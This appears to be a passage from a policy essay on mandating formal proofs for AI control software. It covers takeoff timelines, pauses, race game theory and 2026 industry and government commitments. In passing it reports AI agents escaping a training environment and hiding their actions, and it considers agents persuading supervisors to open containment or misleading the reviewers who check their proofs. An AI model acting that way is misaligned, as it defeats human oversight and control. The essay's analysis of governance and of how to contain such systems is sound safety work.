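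Both statements can be true. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for any AI help with designing, training and debugging later models. This help could be large without speeding up progress if each improvement is harder to find than the last and AI only offsets the added difficulty. A fast takeoff requires AI's contribution to grow faster than the difficulty. METR's figures suggest this has begun at Anthropic, while DeepMind's October figures suggest it had not begun at DeepMind.

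Other forecasts span several years. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, still gives a minimal form of human-level general AI a 50 percent chance by 2028.

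Human-level AI would not necessarily lead to a fast takeoff. i-SCOOP describes a thought experiment in which the first human-level system is so expensive that the world can run only 1,000 copies. If usable computing power grows tenfold a year, the world can run 100 million copies after five years, and DeepMind counts that many as a form of superintelligence. In this scenario, governments would have several years to finish a mandate after human-level AI arrives.

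### Takeoff within a year, in two to four years, or later

No federal mandate could be in force by December 2027, even on the most favourable schedule, and a California law would take effect a month too late. Governments would have to use what already exists, such as contracts, inspections and developers' own promises. A developer could still usefully prove that its control programs meet a specification, but nobody could force a reluctant developer to do so.

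**Between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030,** a narrow domestic mandate is achievable. It would cover programs that control what an AI system can reach, and it could bind developers by September 2028 if Congress acts in 2027 and specification writers start work before then. A veto, or a compliance schedule as slow as that of Sarbanes-Oxley, would delay the mandate until the last year or so of this period or prevent it altogether. Hardware would be only partly ready. If compliant chips went on sale at the end of 2028, they would make up half of computing power by September 2029 and 84 percent by the end of 2030. States could have a treaty, but people would still have to do most of the checking.

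**If a fast takeoff comes after 2031,** everything in the table could be ready except proofs about large neural networks, which have no date. But Harack and colleagues allow five years of serious effort, and a government that spends those years waiting for better evidence will be in the same position as today. Work on specifications and verification hardware is therefore most valuable if takeoff comes after 2031, even though a later takeoff makes that work seem less urgent.

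Takeoff could also begin inside a company long before a product reaches the public. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's acceleration is hard to see in its public models and clear only with its internal ones. A mandate modelled on drug approval would require a safety proof only before a product goes on sale, so it would miss a takeoff that began internally. To matter in a fast takeoff, the mandate would have to cover the agents a developer uses for its own research.

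### Whether AI provers can shorten the schedule

AI already writes proofs faster, as supporters of proofs hoped, but further speedups would hardly bring the domestic date forward. The 20 months to September 2028 consist of eight for passing a law, six for writing rules and six for compliance. Even an instant prover would save at most the weeks of the compliance period that it takes to prove a small control program.

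AI could help more with the design of verification hardware. Suppose that two of the five years go to research and design, and three to manufacturing, installation and agreeing on the details with other states. If AI made research and design ten times faster, the total would fall from 5 years to 3.2. The other steps are harder to speed up, because an advanced chip spends about three months in the factory and a rival state will want its own engineers to examine a design before trusting it.

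A more basic objection is that the prover people need may arrive at the same time as the danger. This applies to proofs about a neural network or its effects on the world, but not to proofs about control programs, whose provers already exist. An AI system that could explain how a leading model works well enough to prove things about it would probably also be very good at building a better one. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and far more capable systems follow within months, people would have only those months to use it for proofs.

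A few months might be enough to find a proof, since Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A proof checker would catch any false step, but people would have to read and understand the specification and world model. At 200 lines an hour, 2.6 million lines would take 13,000 hours, or about a month for 100 full-time specialists who already know the subject. An AI system could help them read, but it could mislead them if it were the system whose behaviour is in question.

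Developers would also have to keep the new prover contained while it worked. As an early step, proved control programs could let people use a dangerous system for a narrow purpose, such as writing proofs, with less risk that it reaches other machines, though they don't make the system itself safe.

### Laws that take effect at a threshold

A legislature that doubts a takeoff is near could pass a mandate now and let it take effect only when AI crosses a stated threshold. Developers would spend almost nothing on compliance if the threshold were never reached, and the legislature would not have to act during a crisis.

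The speed of AI research would be hard to use as a legal threshold, though it is an obvious choice. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, in August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Under a law with a threshold of 2, a difference of 0.03 would have decided whether Anthropic had to comply, while the uncertainty in METR's later estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

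Better measurements would help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how much real research AI does. They propose metrics that would also track whether human oversight keeps up. Any such law would have to give the regulator access to the raw figures, because the developer holds nearly all of them and has a reason to interpret them in its own favor.

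Timing is the harder problem. A threshold has to be reached early enough to leave time for compliance before the takeoff. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. A threshold of 1.2 would have been reached about 14 months before July 2027, the earlier date from their straight-line extrapolation. An assessment like METR's takes about three months, which leaves 11 months. That is long enough for developers to produce proofs if the rules and specifications are already finished, but too short if writing them only begins at that point.

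So preparation should start before the threshold is crossed, even if the duty starts only afterward. The law could also set a date on which the duty begins even if nobody has agreed that the threshold was crossed. The regulator would then have to justify postponing the mandate, rather than prove that a takeoff had started.

### A few critical programs first

A government could start with the few programs whose failure would matter most in a takeoff. Good candidates are the ones that control which outside machines a developer's research agents may contact, guard the model's weights, and log what the agents do. All three can be small, and each has a boundary that people can describe precisely.

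Such a list could be ready well before a general mandate. If a specification for one of these programs is as long as the trusted part of Google's Signal proof, one reviewer could read it in about three and a half weeks. Three teams could work in parallel. If federal agencies then required the proofs in their contracts, companies that sell to the government would have a reason to comply in 2027.

The protection would be narrow. It would reduce the chance that research agents escape or hide their actions, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. It would not protect against a developer that gives a contained system bad instructions, or against agents that persuade their supervisors to open the gate. It would also not slow a takeoff, since the agents could still do all their research inside the limits. But it is the only part of the programme that could be in place in time under even the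 shortest forecasts.

### How much time a pause would have to buy

A pause in frontier development could delay a fast takeoff, leaving more time to put a mandate in place. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the frontier deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

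On this schedule, if a takeoff would otherwise come in December 2027, a nine-month pause would be enough to put a narrow federal mandate in place on the fastest timetable. The pause would have to last about four years for states to be able to verify each other's data centres reliably.

A pause on training alone could even make the hardware problem harder. If factories kept selling ordinary chips, installed computing power would grow about 2.5 times in a year, and the mandate would cover none of the new chips. Once the pause ended, developers could use the extra power to make up much of the lost time. A useful pause would therefore also cover new chips, for instance by allowing large data centres to install them only with a guarantee processor or a connection to one.

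States could verify a pause sooner than most other rules. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that, for example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. Training a large model across many groups needs far more outside traffic than answering users' questions, which needs very little. For example, a group that answers questions at 100,000 tokens a second, with 4 bytes per token, sends out 400 kilobytes a second. For a model with 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, the updates from a single training step come to 200 gigabytes. At 400 kilobytes a second, sending them would take almost six days, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

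Developers can compress these updates or exchange them less often. With thousandfold compression, each exchange would take about eight minutes, and 100,000 exchanges would still take a year and a half. The limit would have to account for further improvements of this kind, and inspectors would have to visit even fairly small data centres, because many of them could train a model together. But the method needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. It could be in use years before chips that check proofs.

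## Whether racing companies and states would accept it

Even a mandate that is ready in time will fail if companies and states reject it, or accept it and cheat. Their choice depends largely on how much one side could gain by racing while the other complies.

### A two-player game

Suppose two rival companies or states each choose whether to comply with a proof mandate or race without proofs. The numbers below show how much each side values each outcome, and only their relative sizes matter.

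- If both comply, each gets 3 − *c*. Here *c* is the safety tax, meaning the money, time or capability that compliance costs.
- If both race, each gets 1.
- If one races while the other complies, the racer gets *P* as long as nobody notices. With probability *d*, the other side notices in time and starts racing too, and then each gets 1.

Against a rival that complies, a racer can therefore expect (1 − *d*)*P* + *d*. Complying pays better when 3 − *c* is larger than this, which means

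*d* > (*P* − 3 + *c*)/(*P* − 1).

A prize of 4 might stand for a bigger share of the market, and a prize of 11 for a fast takeoff in which the winner takes nearly everything. The table gives the detection rate each prize requires.

| Safety tax *c* | Prize *P* = 4 | Prize *P* = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 85% |
| 0 | 33% | 80% |

If AI takeoff is winner-takes-all, only near-certain detection deters cheating, and a lower tax barely changes this. If a secret data centre has only a 30 percent chance of being discovered, cheating is the better choice in every case in the table.

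Punishment can make up for weaker detection. If a detected cheat also suffers a penalty worth *f*, the denominator becomes *P* − 1 + *f*. With a tax of 1 and a prize of 11, a penalty of 10 lowers the required detection rate from 90 percent to 45 percent. But the penalty only works if the other side can still impose it, which may be impossible after a fast takeoff.

Good detection doesn't guarantee an agreement either, because racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. Suppose a side that complies alone gets 0 if it fails to notice that its rival is racing. With a prize of 4, a tax of 1 and detection at 70 percent, a side should comply only if it thinks its rival is at least 75 percent likely to comply. If detection rises to 90 percent, a 12.5 percent likelihood is enough. Better verification therefore also reduces the trust each side needs at the start.

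The problem is much easier if the rule takes away little that anyone wants. For example, a mandate might cover only the small program that controls an agent's network access. If compliance costs 0.1 and cheating saves only that 0.1, then *P* is 3 and the required detection rate is 5 percent, so occasional inspections would be enough.

### What other race models add

In the game above, each side either complies or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 −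 *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the argument runs as follows:

1. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning, rather than letting an equally careful rival win, is worth *se*. So the team gains ε*se*/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. So it loses ε/*n*.
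4. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1.

With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If the two teams are half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), they choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

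Surprisingly, the risk of disaster in the two-team example rises from 50 to 67 percent if both teams know each other's capability, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Published capability figures could therefore make a race more dangerous. This favours zero-knowledge proofs, which let a team show that it keeps a rule without revealing how far ahead it is. However, the model contains no agreement that the teams could verify or enforce, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

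The length of the race also affects whether rivals can respond to an unsafe developer. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safe developers give up some of their payoff and advance one step per round, while unsafe ones advance faster. An unsafe developer moving 1.5 times as fast would win a 6-step race in 4 rounds, leaving its rivals little time to respond, but would need 40 rounds to win a 60-step race. In the model, the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety, so the model leaves out the disaster that matters most in a takeoff, one that also harms everybody who complied.

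People behave similarly when they play such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate pay, but added to a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Attitudes to risk explained only part of the unsafe choices, and early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also contributed. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that companies in second or third place will be the hardest to persuade.

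All these models take the size of the prize as given. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, disputes it, arguing that supporters of racing overestimate its benefits and underestimate its risks, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If a lone racer has a 50 percent chance of losing control of its AI and ending up with nothing, a prize of 11 is worth only 5.5, and the required detection rate falls from 90 to 78 percent. This argument affects behaviour only if the racers believe it, and a government that fears its rival's victory as much as a disaster will not find it very reassuring.

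With more than two players, the least cautious one may decide the outcome, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies it to AI and cites a 2020 survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that found 72 projects on general AI in 37 countries. If each project independently had a 99 percent chance of complying, the chance that all 72 complied would be just under half. Far fewer projects can afford to train a frontier model, so control over large numbers of chips makes the problem more manageable.

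### How large the safety tax would be

Supporters of proofs can reasonably expect the financial part of the tax to be small, because many systems can share the cost. Nearly half the work on the seL4 proof produced tools that later projects could reuse, and a public specification can serve every developer. If a specification costs $5 million to write and review, and 500 systems use it, each system's share is $10,000. The computing for a proof as long as one of Claude's longer library proofs might add about $7,000.

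Leading AI companies care more about time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, delayed the company's next round of pretraining by at least six weeks, to January. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A proof about a control program need not cause such a delay, because an AI prover can work on it while the model trains.

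The strongest objection is that systems able to supply proofs may be weaker or slower. Sharing costs doesn't solve this, because every system still loses capability. How much capability and speed they lose depends on the rule. In Sankar and colleagues' experiments, agents lost almost no capability under simple rules but became far less useful under a ban on all changes. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day loses 20 seconds if each proof takes 2 milliseconds, and over five and a half hours if each takes 2 seconds.

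Requiring proofs about the neural network itself would impose a far higher tax, because today's leading systems couldn't run at all under such a rule. In the game, both sides do worse by complying than by racing once the tax exceeds 2, so no company or state would sign, however good the detection. A mandate limited to control programs and logs has a much better chance of being accepted.

Delay also harms a company less when its rivals wait too. A company that waits six weeks alone may lose customers to a rival, as well as the six weeks. This is why some developers that slow down voluntarily also ask for shared rules.

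### What companies and governments accepted in 2026

Letting outsiders test AI systems, slowing down, and supplying safety proofs are separate commitments that are easy to confuse. A company may allow the tests but refuse to change its plans, or slow down for a while but reject any duty to supply proofs.

| Who | Testing by outsiders | Going slower | Being bound by proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, under agreements it negotiates | Yes, and wants rivals to accept the same limits | No offer |
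| Anthropic | Yes, and wants a law that requires it | Yes, and has delayed a model on its own | No offer |
| Planned industry standards body | Yes, by auditors it would certify | No commitment | No offer |
| US government | Yes, through voluntary audits | Not if China would pull far ahead | No offer |
| China | Supports AI that people can review, but has not offered foreign inspections | No commitment | No offer |

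*People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared, evolving limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. The pause is better evidence than the proposal that OpenAI is willing to slow down, though the company could end it at any time.

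Altman and Brockman want to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower scores are better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) even though they help competitors judge its position, because he considered shared safety measures urgent enough to justify this. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that outsiders can't verify the scores, which come from OpenAI's internal code.

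A cryptographic proof could fix that, because Liang and colleagues' method can prove a test score such as perplexity without revealing the model. Nobody at OpenAI has offered to be bound by proof, but this limit is precise enough to enforce with one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that the perplexity score makes a poor limit by itself. It leaves out much of what makes models capable, developers can manipulate it, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that the score doesn't measure. For example, a developer could raise the perplexity by mixing a little random guessing into the model's predictions before the test, then remove it afterwards.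 A cryptographic proof of the misleading score would still be valid.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the capability of the best such models. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would, because a cap would make companies try harder to improve models in other ways. Kaplan's reply therefore shows willingness to be measured, and some willingness to be slowed, provided a better measure is used.

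In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes furthest towards binding rules. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wants a federal law that covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of the frontier. Formal proof is not one of the five principles. Anthropic has also promised that when a model advances the frontier, it will wait until 14 days after training before using that model for research on future models. A proof that a control program enforces the rule "this model accepts no research jobs before a stated date" could make that promise checkable, but somebody would first have to define a research job.

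Amodei rejects a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This amounts to giving the prize in the game a very high value, which would also make a treaty difficult. Amodei still wants to coordinate with China while continuing export controls.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body for frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). OpenAI confirmed the work in September, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify auditors. It is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. But brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies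 originally wanted federal oversight too, but that plan didn't win enough support inside the administration.

Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against such a body. If it is created, it could still help with proofs, because its members could agree on one specification for network limits and require each other to meet it without waiting for Congress. A company that disliked the specification could leave, so the arrangement would do more to show that proofs are practical than to restrain companies.

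Two AI companies have agreed to let outside assessors work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that six people from METR received access similar to an employee's, and compares them to bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish its findings, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

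These arrangements are the clearest sign that companies will accept testing. They don't give the assessors power to stop a project, and the company still decides what the public may read. They could still make a proof mandate work better, because an assessor with employee-like access can check whether agents really have to go through the control program and whether the installed version is the one the proof covers.

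**The White House.** In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The vice president said the same day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

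Trump's own statements changed during the autumn. The Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity. By early November, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he again opposed robust regulation. His condition about China leaves room for a domestic mandate that puts little burden on American companies, but a rule that slowed them would need Chinese participation or at least a comfortable American lead.

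**Chip controls and China.** The US government has been more willing to slow China's AI development than its own. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule from November that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely.

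Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that export controls can either raise or lower safety. When everyone's capability is known, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between competitors. A larger lead lets it take more care, but if the controls double both the lead and the enmity, safety doesn't improve. The leader also has to use its lead for safety, which export controls don't require.

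China's published position favours international rules but rejects controls of this kind. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for AI that stays under human control and that people can review, monitor and trace. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Neither the initiative nor Li's proposal offers foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centres. In his essay, Amodei welcomes steps by the White House towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline shows that both governments see a shared danger, but each still decides what to report.

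Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called on 22 September for international oversight of frontier AI. The following day, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from the same week, proposes common measurements and incident reports, with the United States in the lead. Common measurements would be a useful start for a treaty, because states must agree on what to prove before they can exchange proofs.

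### Secrecy and sovereignty

Companies and states both have secrets they would rather keep than reveal for the sake of an agreement. Zero-knowledge proofs reduce how much they must reveal, but inspectors still have to know where the machines are, and the location of a military data centre may be as sensitive as the model inside it. Governments may well demand an exemption for military systems, which could leave the AI their rivals fear most outside the agreement.

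A proof checker alone poses little threat to sovereignty, because each state can use its own. A chip that runs only code with a safety proof is much harder to accept, because whoever can change the chip's rules could in principle shut down another country's hospitals or weapons research. China has already objected to less intrusive controls. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had back doors.

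A treaty could require both states to sign every change to the rules, as a provable meta-contract would. Each state would also want evidence that the chip has no hidden way to bypass this requirement, and would probably prefer a domestically made chip. Devices at the edge of a data centre that only record traffic are therefore likely to be more acceptable than chips that can block computation. Because these recorders can't prevent violations, the treaty would depend more on detecting them in time.

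### Open-weight models

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer can prove that its own control program limits the model, but the proof doesn't cover copies that others run without that program. The developer's promise to comply therefore gives very little assurance once the weights are public.

A mandate could instead apply to whoever runs the model. Cloud companies and owners of large data centres could require an accepted proof for the control program around any powerful agent, whether or not its weights are public. This would not affect most research and small-scale use. It would also not cover people who have enough chips of their own, a group that grows as models become cheaper to run. A government that considers even a few such users too dangerous would have to forbid the release of the weights, and would need other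 states to do the same.

Open-weight models also limit how long the leading companies will agree to slow down. If these models are six months behind the frontier, and the leading companies slow to half speed while everyone else continues as before, the gap closes in a year. In practice it might take longer, since open-weight developers learn from the frontier models and would have less to copy. But a company that expects to lose its lead within a year or two will probably accept a slower pace only if the rule also covers the developers who are catching up.
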